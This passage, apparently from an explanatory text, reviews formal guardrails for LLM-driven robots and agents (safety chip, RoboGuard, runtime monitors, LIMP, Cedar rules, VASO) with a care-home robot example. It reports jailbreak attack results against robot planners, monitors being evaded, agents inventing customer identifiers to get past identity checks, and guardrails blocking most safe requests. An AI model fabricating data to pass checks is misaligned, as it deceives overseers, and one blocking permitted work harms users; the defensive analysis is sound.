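The chip enforces the same formulas that define a violation, so its perfect safety scores are less informative than the fact that the planner still reached its goal in 98% of runs. In the row for unchecked formulas, translation errors let some violations through and also kept the robot from finishing some tasks.

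The researchers then tested a real robot dog with up to ten rules per task. With the chip, the robot again followed every rule, and the success rate was 98%. When the rules were only in the prompt, the planner followed them in 75% of runs with fewer than five rules, but in none with more than five. A current model would probably do better than GPT-4 did. In three other tests, the rules contradicted the task. The chip safely aborted these tasks, whereas the planners without it tried to finish them and broke the rules.

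All of this assumes the chip has perfect information. The simulator supplied the true state of every object, and the trials on the real robot assumed no mechanical failures. If WASH-GRIPPER fails but reports success, the automaton will record a clean gripper and the chip will allow the meal.

### Rules for the present scene

The safety chip needs an expert to check rules about particular rooms and objects, which is impractical for a robot that keeps entering new places. In RoboGuard, a language model writes these rules instead. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, gave the model three general rules: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone and avoid potentially hazardous areas.

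As the robot moves, it updates a map of places and objects. A language model separate from the planner takes in the map, the general rules and a description of what the robot can do. It reasons step by step and writes temporal-logic rules for the current scene. This model does not receive the user's request, which makes it harder for a malicious user to influence. In one trial, a user told the robot to find a person and run into them. The map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. Once the robot had found someone, RoboGuard added a rule against driving into that person.

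A program then uses an automaton to check the planner's proposal against the scene rules. The stated aim is to follow the proposal as far as the rules allow, but the published algorithm returns the whole proposal if it satisfies the rules and otherwise returns only the rules. So if one errand out of ten is forbidden, the robot needs a new plan to do the other nine.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the resulting plan always satisfies the scene rules, whatever the planner proposed. They acknowledge that safety still depends on whether those rules match what the designers meant.

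The simulation tests of RoboGuard covered seven kinds of harmful request, with ten wordings of each and three types of surroundings. Under the strongest attack prepared in advance, the planner produced harmful plans in 92.3% of trials without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. An attacker who could see RoboGuard's internal state raised the rate with RoboGuard to 5.2%. On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard stopped all 35 harmful requests and allowed all ten safe ones. Ten is a small sample, though, since a system that wrongly refused a quarter of safe requests would still have about a 6% chance of allowing all ten.

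RoboGuard depends heavily on how well the language model writes the rules. In one set of trials, removing the model's step-by-step reasoning raised the rate of harmful plans from 4.3% to 12.8%. Also making its output more random raised the rate to 25.7%.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) obtained less favourable results in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, which compared several systems on 300 dangerous and 300 safe requests in a simulated home. The table shows results for three of these systems with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the planner. AgentSpec applies fixed rules without a language model, while RoboSafe uses a language model to reason about every action just before it happens.

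| System | Attacks that ended in harm | Safe requests blocked | Time taken for safe tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 41.9% | – | 1 |
| AgentSpec | 31.6% | 3.7% | Slightly over 1 |
| RoboGuard | 23.7% | 3.3% | 15 |
| RoboSafe | 15.1% | 74.9% | 20 |

RoboGuard prevented nearly half of the harm and rarely blocked a safe request, but it made the robot much slower. The slowdown was smaller with GPT-4o as the planner, when the robot took 2.8 times as long as normal. RoboSafe prevented more harm but made the robot almost useless. With GPT-4o, it blocked 91% of safe requests, and the robot completed only 11% of safe tasks, compared with 65% without protection. The harm rate with RoboGuard was far higher here than in its developers' tests, perhaps because household dangers such as fire, poisoning and electric shock are more varied than the seven harms they chose.

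RoboGuard also performs poorly on requests that mix legitimate and harmful instructions. Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, tested it on 97 longer requests, most of which combined legitimate jobs with a single harmful one. It handled only 16.5% correctly, and 9.3% led to a harmful plan. In the remaining 74%, it avoided the harm, but the plan was incomplete or wrong, or the robot refused the entire request.

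Every harmful plan that passed was the result of a faulty scene rule. For example, one request was to put an oven mitt on the counter and leave the oven on with its door open. The language model wrote

**G** ¬*switch off oven*,

which forbids the robot to turn the oven off. The checker then enforced this rule correctly.

Taheri and colleagues compared RoboGuard with their own system, which judges each part of a request separately and handled 83.5% correctly. All the systems used GPT-4o, so a newer model might write better rules for RoboGuard, but the proof would still not show that those rules were right.

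### What blocking cannot do

A monitor blocks only what its rules describe. Like a plan checker, it will let the robot bring a resident out to a stranger if no rule covers who may request this.

Blocking an unsafe step also doesn't ensure that the agent finds a safe one. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah (2026) tested two small language models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on airline and retail customer service. A monitor stopped up to 94% of the actions that broke the rules, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without breaking a rule. After a block, GPT-OSS-20B recovered 21% of the time on simpler tasks, and recovery was close to zero on complex retail tasks. Many of the completed tasks were unsafe because the models had invented customer identifiers to get past the identity check.

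Dantas and colleagues give the evidence for this effect their lowest rating because it comes from a single study. The effect may be weaker in more capable models, or when a monitor is combined with a plan checked in advance, as in He and colleagues' system.

A monitor can't undo a step it has already allowed. Suppose an agent wants to replace a resident's lunch with a sugar-free one. It calls CANCEL-ORDER, which no rule forbids. The monitor then blocks the new order because the resident's dietary record is missing. The monitor followed its rules both times, but the resident has no lunch. A check before the cancellation would have prevented this only if it had also covered the new order, which the agent had not generated yet.

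Engineers can solve this problem by having the software accept the new order before it cancels the old one. They can require a person's approval for irreversible steps, such as sending a message. But they have to identify those steps in advance, and a person who approves hundreds a day may stop reading them carefully.

### When stopping is unsafe

A monitor that only blocks actions works well if doing nothing is safe. In terms of the recovery condition, the stopped state has to be in R. A wheeled robot standing in an empty corridor usually meets this requirement. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, so its backup may be to circle where it won't hit anything. A spacecraft can wait in a safe orbit.

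Stopping can be dangerous even for a slow robot on the ground. If the care-home robot stops while guiding a resident across the car park, it could leave her standing among moving cars. Leading her to the nearest seat would be a better backup, but it requires finding a free seat, planning a route and noticing whether she is unsteady. That makes it much harder to certify than a brake.

The home can avoid such a complicated backup by applying the recovery condition before GUIDE starts. It could allow GUIDE only on indoor routes with handrails and staff nearby, so that stopping and calling for help is adequate at every point. However, the robot then couldn't walk a resident to his daughter's car.

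A robot can violate some rules by stopping too early. For example, one rule in the safety-chip experiments required the robot to close the fridge if it had ever opened it. The chip lets the robot walk away from the open fridge, because it could still return and close it, but doesn't let the robot end the task until the fridge is closed. However, the chip can only block actions and request new ones, so the fridge stays open if the planner never proposes closing it.

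A Simplex backup can act on its own, so the home could certify a skill that turns off the oven and let the monitor run it without the planner's agreement. This is harder when there are several hazards at once. If the oven is on and a resident is leaning on the robot for balance, going to the kitchen could make her fall, while staying with her leaves a fire risk. The monitor can't rank these dangers, so the engineers have to decide beforehand which backup takes priority.

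## Translating requests and observations into symbols

Plan checkers, monitors and computed planners work with symbols such as *handled*, *washed* and *serve*. They can prove that *serve* never follows *handled* without *washed* in between. This proof protects the residents only if the rule is the one the home wanted and *washed* is true only when the gripper is clean.

Quartey divides the assumptions behind such proofs into three: that the robot has interpreted the request correctly, that its actions have had the effects the planner expected, and that its picture of its surroundings is still accurate. The first is false if the care-home robot clears table four when the carer wanted it laid, the second if a wash leaves cleaner on the gripper, and the third if the robot's map still shows the food cart where it stood yesterday. A checker with no bugs could accept the plan in all three cases.

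### From an instruction to a formula

Quartey's system LIMP translates an instruction into temporal logic and plans the robot's route from the result. In one worked example from its prompt, the robot has to visit a blue sofa, then a laptop, and then fetch a brown bag for someone standing by the sink. A language model first writes a formula that names only the objects:

**F**(*blue sofa* ∧ **F**(*laptop* ∧ **F**(*brown bag* ∧ **F** *sink*))).

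It then replaces the names with skill calls, so that "brown bag" becomes "go near the bag, then pick it up". It also has to specify which bag. The instruction describes the bag as "between the television and the kettle on the left of the green seat". In the example answer, the kettle is to the left of the seat, but the words could equally mean that the bag is. If the room contains a different bag that fits each reading, the planner can prove that it followed the formula and still bring the wrong bag.

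Next, LIMP looks for the objects. Vision models search images from the robot's earlier tour of the building and mark each match on a three-dimensional map. A program discards the matches that don't fit the description. It works out "left of" from the origin of the map's coordinates, so a carer facing the other way may mean the opposite. Finally, LIMP turns the formula into an automaton and plans a route that treats forbidden areas as obstacles.

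Quartey tested LIMP on 150 instructions in five real environments, with one attempt each and no human corrections. The table compares LIMP with a planner that lists steps in words and with Code as Policies, which writes a program. All three used the same version of GPT-4. A plan counted as successful if it met every constraint in the instruction.

| Kind of instruction | Number | LIMP: order correct | LIMP: successful | Listed steps: successful | Program: successful |
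|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed object descriptions | 24 | 88% | 79% | 75% | 46% |
| Complex language | 25 | 80% | 76% | 96% | 68% |
| Simple phrasing | 25 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Complex order | 37 | 76% | 65% | 35% | 38% |
| Order and spatial constraints | 39 | 92% | 79% | 38% | 38% |
| All | 150 | 87% | 79% | 63% | 55% |

LIMP was much better at instructions about order and avoidance, which temporal logic expresses well. Its planner builds every plan to satisfy the formula, so when a plan's steps were in the wrong order, the formula was probably wrong too. A newer model would make fewer of these translation mistakes, but any that remained would still produce a plan with a valid proof.

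The planner that listed steps did better on instructions with complex language. In one, the speaker says they like fruit and asks for "something I would like" on the yellow sofa. That planner could guess a suitable fruit, whereas LIMP's translation was not designed to fill in details the speaker had left out.

LIMP can also show the user its interpretation in plain English and accept corrections before the robot moves. Zuzuárregui and Carpin automate this review for farm robots in *As You Wish*. One language model writes the mission, and another separately writes the formula. A program generates sample runs that satisfy the formula, and an arbiter, either a person or a third model from a different company, decides whether they match the request. If the arbiter approves, a model checker compares the mission with the formula.

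This procedure can catch a mistake that only one of the models makes, but an ambiguous request may mislead them all in the same way. The sample runs show only what the formula allows, so the arbiter never sees a good run that the formula wrongly forbids, and it sees a bad run that the formula wrongly allows only if that run is in the sample.

### Turning a written policy into code

Many organisations already have their rules in writing. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, convert such documents into Cedar, a language from Amazon Web Services for rules about who may do what. A separate program then checks each of the agent's tool calls against the rules. The conversion has four steps:

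1. A program reads the descriptions of the agent's tools and lists the names and types of data that the rules may use.
2. A language model reads the policy, the agent's instructions and the tool descriptions, and writes Cedar rules.
3. A conventional checking program looks for syntax errors, unknown names, contradictions and rules that have no effect. The model gets up to three more attempts to fix them.
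4. Another language model judges whether the rules match the meaning of the original text.

The third step gives a definite answer, but a rule can pass it and still be the wrong rule. Only the fourth step checks for this mistake, and it relies on a language model's judgment.

Mondl and colleagues tested the method on an 88-rule policy for a medical-records agent. Hong and colleagues had written the policy and coded 23 of its rules by hand. To measure coverage, Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs of the agent and counted how many the Cedar rules would have blocked. Even among runs recorded with the hand-coded rules in force, Cedar would have blocked 167 of 300 ordinary runs and 42 of 49 runs with adversarial requests. Mondl and colleagues conclude that their rules cover more of the policy than the hand-coded ones. Many of the runs that Cedar didn't block only looked up information.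 In every test, Cedar blocked 94% to 100% of the runs that tried to add something to a record.

Block rates are a poor measure of coverage, because a single rule against adding anything to a record would have scored 100% on that last test. The two rules that applied most often, 416 times each, require the agent to confirm the patient's identity and get the user's approval before it adds anything. The benchmark had no safety policy, so its tasks weren't designed around such approvals, and these two rules may account for most of the blocks. Some of the other blocks came from rules a language model had copied from Hong and colleagues' software, not from the written policy. Mondl and colleagues did not measure how many useful tasks the agent could still complete. A better test would try each of the 88 rules on some calls it should allow and some it should block.

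People still have to review a good deal. According to comments in the rule files, four of the policy's eight sections, covering matters such as clinical reasoning and how to refuse misuse, have no Cedar rules because they require judgement about text. Engineers can read and audit the Cedar rules, just as He and colleagues validated Soteria's formulas by hand. But Cedar evaluates each call without any record of earlier ones, so for a rule such as "get approval first", other code has to determine from the conversation whether the user has approved. A reviewer needs to check that code too.

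### Learning a rule from examples

*CEDAR* (Chen, Velasquez and Trivedi, 2026), which is unrelated to the Cedar language, uses an automaton instead of a written formula. A language model answers many yes-or-no questions about short sequences of events. For the hygiene rule, it should reject *handled*, *serve* and accept *handled*, *washed*, *serve*. A learning algorithm builds the automaton from the answers, allowing for some of them being wrong. The agent or a person then looks for sequences that the automaton wrongly accepts or rejects, and the algorithm uses these counterexamples to revise it.

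CEDAR represents skills as automata too, so a program can combine a skill with a rule. The combined automaton accepts exactly the sequences that both originals accept. In the video game Minecraft, the skill for mining diamonds had 7 states and the rule "sleep at night" had 9. The combination needed only 17 of the 63 possible pairs of states. In all five trials the agent found a diamond and followed the rule, while four versions of program-writing agents never did both in the same trial. With only five trials, however, a true success rate as low as 48% would be consistent with this result.

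Chen and colleagues distinguish this exact combination from a certificate that the automata match the instruction. The combination is exact even if the system learned the wrong automata. Before learning starts, the system also selects symbols from a list of 1,429, based on which ones it predicts it will need. Suppose the care home tells a robot not to serve anyone who is asleep, but the robot has no symbol for "asleep". The learned automaton can't express the rule, so it will accept lunches for sleeping residents, and combining it with SERVE-MEAL will preserve that mistake.

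Human counterexamples can correct an automaton, but they can also introduce errors. One of the researchers supplied 17 counterexamples for three Minecraft rules. Someone who misunderstood the instruction would have taught the system the wrong rule, and the language model's answers would not have revealed the error if the model had misinterpreted the instruction in the same way.

### Linking propositions to sensor readings

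Even with the right formula, some piece of code has to decide when *washed* is true. In *VASO*, a language model writes this code as part of the skill. Each skill consists of:

- global rules that apply to every skill, such as "stop after seeing a person"
- a local rule that describes what this skill should do
- a labelling function, which is code that works out from the robot's readings and commands which propositions are true
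- a plan template, which shows the planner how to use the skill.

The labelling function and the template together form the skill's contract.

A model checker first tests whether the local rule is compatible with the global rules. In the experiments, 89% of new skills passed, rising to 97% after one round of revision. The test only requires that some possible run satisfies all the rules, so it can miss conflicts. In one example from the paper, a local rule required a robot to drive forward after seeing a person, although a global rule required it to stop. Both rules hold in a run where an obstacle is always present and nobody ever appears, so the test as defined would accept the pair. The next check would expose the conflict.

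In that check, a second language model writes a plan from the contract, and the model checker searches the plan for a run that breaks a rule. If it finds one, the first language model is given the broken rule and revises the contract. The language models don't change. The correction is in the skill, so it also improves later plans.

For example, a drone had to stay below 10 metres, but its template made it climb at 1 metre per second for ten seconds. The drone would reach the limit and rise slightly further before it received the next command. A one-line change to the template halved the climbing speed.

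*VASO* reports 97.2% compliance with the formal rules after fewer than 100 training samples, although its main comparison gives 96.6%. A method that retrained the language model reached 93.5%. These figures are the average share of rules that a plan satisfies, so the share of plans that satisfy every rule may be lower. With five rules per plan, 97.2% compliance could mean that as many as 14% of the plans broke a rule.

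The researchers warn that nobody has verified the labelling functions, and that a mistake in one can invalidate the formal guarantee. They give the example of a drone with a speed limit of 1 metre per second. It moves north at 0.8 metres per second, east at 0.6 and upwards at 0.5. A faulty function leaves out the vertical movement and calculates

√(0.8² + 0.6²) = 1.0,

so the plan passes. The true speed is

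√(0.8² + 0.6² + 0.5²) = 1.12.

The same plan fails with a correct handwritten function. The researchers found such mistakes uncommon, and using machine-written functions lowered the final compliance score by less than 1%.

The altitude function printed in the same appendix appears to contain another mistake. The drone's commands count downward movement as positive, but the function treats their sum as height. A climb of 20 metres therefore comes out as −20 metres, which is below the 10-metre limit. The model checker did detect the altitude violation, so the researchers presumably ran a corrected version.

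The care home could have the same problem with its gripper. Suppose the cleaning fluid is blue, and the labelling function sets *washed* to true when a camera detects no blue on the gripper. After a poor rinse, the remaining fluid may be too faint for the camera to detect. The plan checker will then accept the plan and the runtime monitor will allow the meal. Adding a third checker would not help if it used the same camera test.

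The certificate for WASH-GRIPPER may also be wrong if the engineers used that camera to count successful washes. If the wash really fails 2% of the time and the camera misses half of the failures, the robot will treat a dirty gripper as clean after one wash in a hundred, and every lunch in the log will appear to satisfy the hygiene rule. No proof about the symbols would reveal this, but the home could discover it by swabbing the gripper after a random sample of washes.

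Proofs that hold against any behaviour of the environment have the same limitation. In *SafeTap*, Rodríguez and Sánchez use reactive synthesis to build a filter that stops a four-legged robot from galloping on slippery ground, whatever commands it receives from a language model. If the sensors classify a wet floor as dry, the filter will let the robot gallop.

### Predicted effects and outdated maps

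A learned skill usually outputs only motor commands, so a planner cannot directly determine what the skill is about to achieve. Quartey's PACTS trains each skill to output a short series of movements and a forecast of their effects. For every step, the forecast gives each proposition a score between 0 and 1, and the planner treats propositions that score above 0.5 as true. The planner uses these forecasts to decide whether the skill has succeeded or whether to make a new plan.

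PACTS generates the movements and the forecast together because a robot can often do several reasonable things from the same position, such as pushing a block left or right. A separate predictor might forecast the result of a left push when the robot is about to push right.

In a simulated block-pushing task, the best version of PACTS earned the maximum score of 1 in all seven test runs and predicted the propositions with 93.8% accuracy. Separate models for movements and effects averaged a score of 0.83 and an accuracy of 79.4%. On two more realistic kitchen tasks, PACTS made more accurate predictions in two of four configurations and less accurate ones in the other two.

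Quartey also showed the planner recovering from interference. While the robot was aligning a block, an adversary closed a door the robot had already opened. The forecasts changed to show a closed door, so the planner ran the door-opening skill again before returning to the block. No one had trained the robot on that sequence as a whole.

These forecasts are useful for planning but, as Quartey points out, they are not independent evidence that an action worked. PACTS makes each forecast before the movement. A version of WASH-GRIPPER trained this way might predict *washed* because its movements usually clean the gripper, even when the tap has run dry. Later camera images can correct the forecast only if they show that the gripper wasn't washed. The home's monitor should therefore not allow a meal just because the skill predicted *washed*.

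Quartey's third question arises whenever the robot moves something. In one simulated garden, a robot takes a ball from under a table and leaves it beside a conifer. If the next instruction concerns the same ball, a robot using the original map will go back to the table. A system called REALM avoids this by updating the map with the position where the robot planned to leave the ball. But if the robot drops the ball on the way, the updated map will be wrong too. Quartey tested REALM with simulated movements and computer-generated images, so the test did not show whether real observations would correct such an error.

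### Plans that keep every rule

Even if the home's formulas match the written rules, its sensors are accurate and its maps are up to date, the planner can still produce a plan that nobody wants. A checker's verdict depends only on the symbols it receives, so if a good run and a bad run produce the same symbols, it has to accept both or reject both. To separate them, engineers must add a proposition whose value differs between the two runs, and a sensor, a record or a person has to supply that value.

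This gives a practical way to tell which unwanted plans a better checker could catch:

| Unwanted plan | What makes it unwanted | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Told to get table four "sorted", the robot clears away a resident's unfinished jigsaw | The carer only wanted places laid around it | A question to the carer |
| The robot leaves the food cart in front of a fire exit | The position of the cart | A checker with one more rule |
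| An airline agent buys an upgrade so that it can cancel the ticket | The customer never asked for an upgrade | A checker that flags unrequested effects |
| An agent opens a patient's records for a curious neighbour | The neighbour's reason for asking | Someone who looks into the request |
| A nephew has the robot fetch his confused aunt so that she will sign over her house | What he wants from the meeting | Someone who knows the family |

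With the jigsaw, a better checker could at least detect that the request is ambiguous. The robot could ask a language model for several translations of "sorted" and convert each into an automaton. A program can compare two automata exactly and find a run that only one of them accepts, such as one that puts the jigsaw away. The robot could then ask the carer about that run. This works only if the model's translations include both meanings, and the carer still has to choose between them.

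The blocked fire exit is the easiest case because the robot's map already contains the cart and the exit, so one new rule is enough. A resident's oxygen tube trailing across the corridor is harder if the robot can't recognise oxygen tubes, because engineers then can't write a usable rule about them. As Quartey notes, a fact can affect a task even if the instruction never mentions it, and failing to see an object is not evidence that it isn't there.

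A more general checker could compare the plan's predicted effects with those the request calls for. It would flag the airline upgrade without a specific rule about upgrades. However, it could flag only effects that appear in the skill descriptions, and it would need a way to ignore harmless ones, such as the robot moving a chair to reach a table.

The last two cases depend on purpose. The medical policy that Mondl and colleagues translated allows the agent to use records only for patient care. Their Cedar rule enforces this by checking that the "purpose" field in a tool call contains the words "patient care". But the agent fills in that field itself, so the rule will stop an agent that enters "research" but not one that enters "patient care" on the neighbour's behalf.

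Similarly, the nephew may be on the home's list of approved visitors, and his request may produce the same skill calls as a niece's invitation to tea. The home could require a member of staff to be present whenever a resident signs a document, but the robot only guides the aunt to the lounge, and its trace doesn't show what happens there. To prevent the harm, someone would have to infer the nephew's purpose from other evidence, such as his earlier questions about her bank account. A language model might make this inference well, perhaps better than a busy carer, but its judgement could still wrongly block the niece or let the nephew through.

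### Adding a rule after each failure

Supporters of formal checking can reply that no set of rules starts out complete, and that engineers can add a rule whenever something goes wrong. The checker then applies that rule to every later plan. Aviation has become much safer partly by learning from accidents in this way. The methods above also make new rules less work to add. *VASO* turns a failed check into a better skill, and Chen and colleagues' system can learn from a failed run.

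A simple calculation shows how far this can go. Suppose hazard *i* occurs on average rᵢ times a month, and the home adds a perfect rule as soon as it has happened once. The chance that it has not yet happened after t months is e^(−rᵢt), so the expected number of failures per month at that point is

Σ rᵢ e^(−rᵢt).

Suppose the home starts with 10 common hazards that each occur once a month and 1,000 rare ones that each occur once in 1,000 months.

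| Time since the robot arrived | Failures per month from common hazards | Failures per month from rare hazards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 1.00 | 11.00 |
| 1 year | Almost 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 10 years | Almost 0 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The new rules prevent 91% of failures within a year. They improve little after that, because most of the rare hazards have not happened yet. A company with 100 similar homes could do much better by sharing every new rule, with each home having about 0.30 failures a month after one year and almost none after ten. The reply is therefore strong for accidents that recur in many places.

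The calculation assumes that people notice each failure and identify its cause. If a resident falls ill two days after a contaminated lunch and the robot's log records the gripper as clean, people may not connect the illness to the lunch. Chen and colleagues say that counterexamples help only if someone or something recognises the mistake. Learning from the first failure is also a poor method when that failure could kill a resident.

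New rules can also conflict with old ones. A rule against disturbing sleeping residents may prevent the robot from bringing lunch to a diabetic resident who must eat by noon. A model checker can detect the conflict in advance, but the staff have to decide which rule takes priority. Mondl and colleagues warn that if rules become too restrictive, developers may switch the protection off.

The reply is weakest against people who want to misuse the robot, because they can adapt. After a stranger asks for a resident at the street door, the home may restrict such requests to approved visitors, but the nephew is an approved visitor. If the home then bans private meetings in the lounge, he can ask the robot to bring his aunt to the garden instead, and the niece can no longer have tea with her in the lounge.

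The home could try to cover every such case with a single rule:

**G** ¬*harmful*.

This is clear as a formula, and a checker could enforce it, but some labelling function would have to decide whether *harmful* is true of the nephew's request. If a language model makes that decision, as one does when it writes RoboGuard's scene rules, the checker will enforce the model's answer even if it is wrong.
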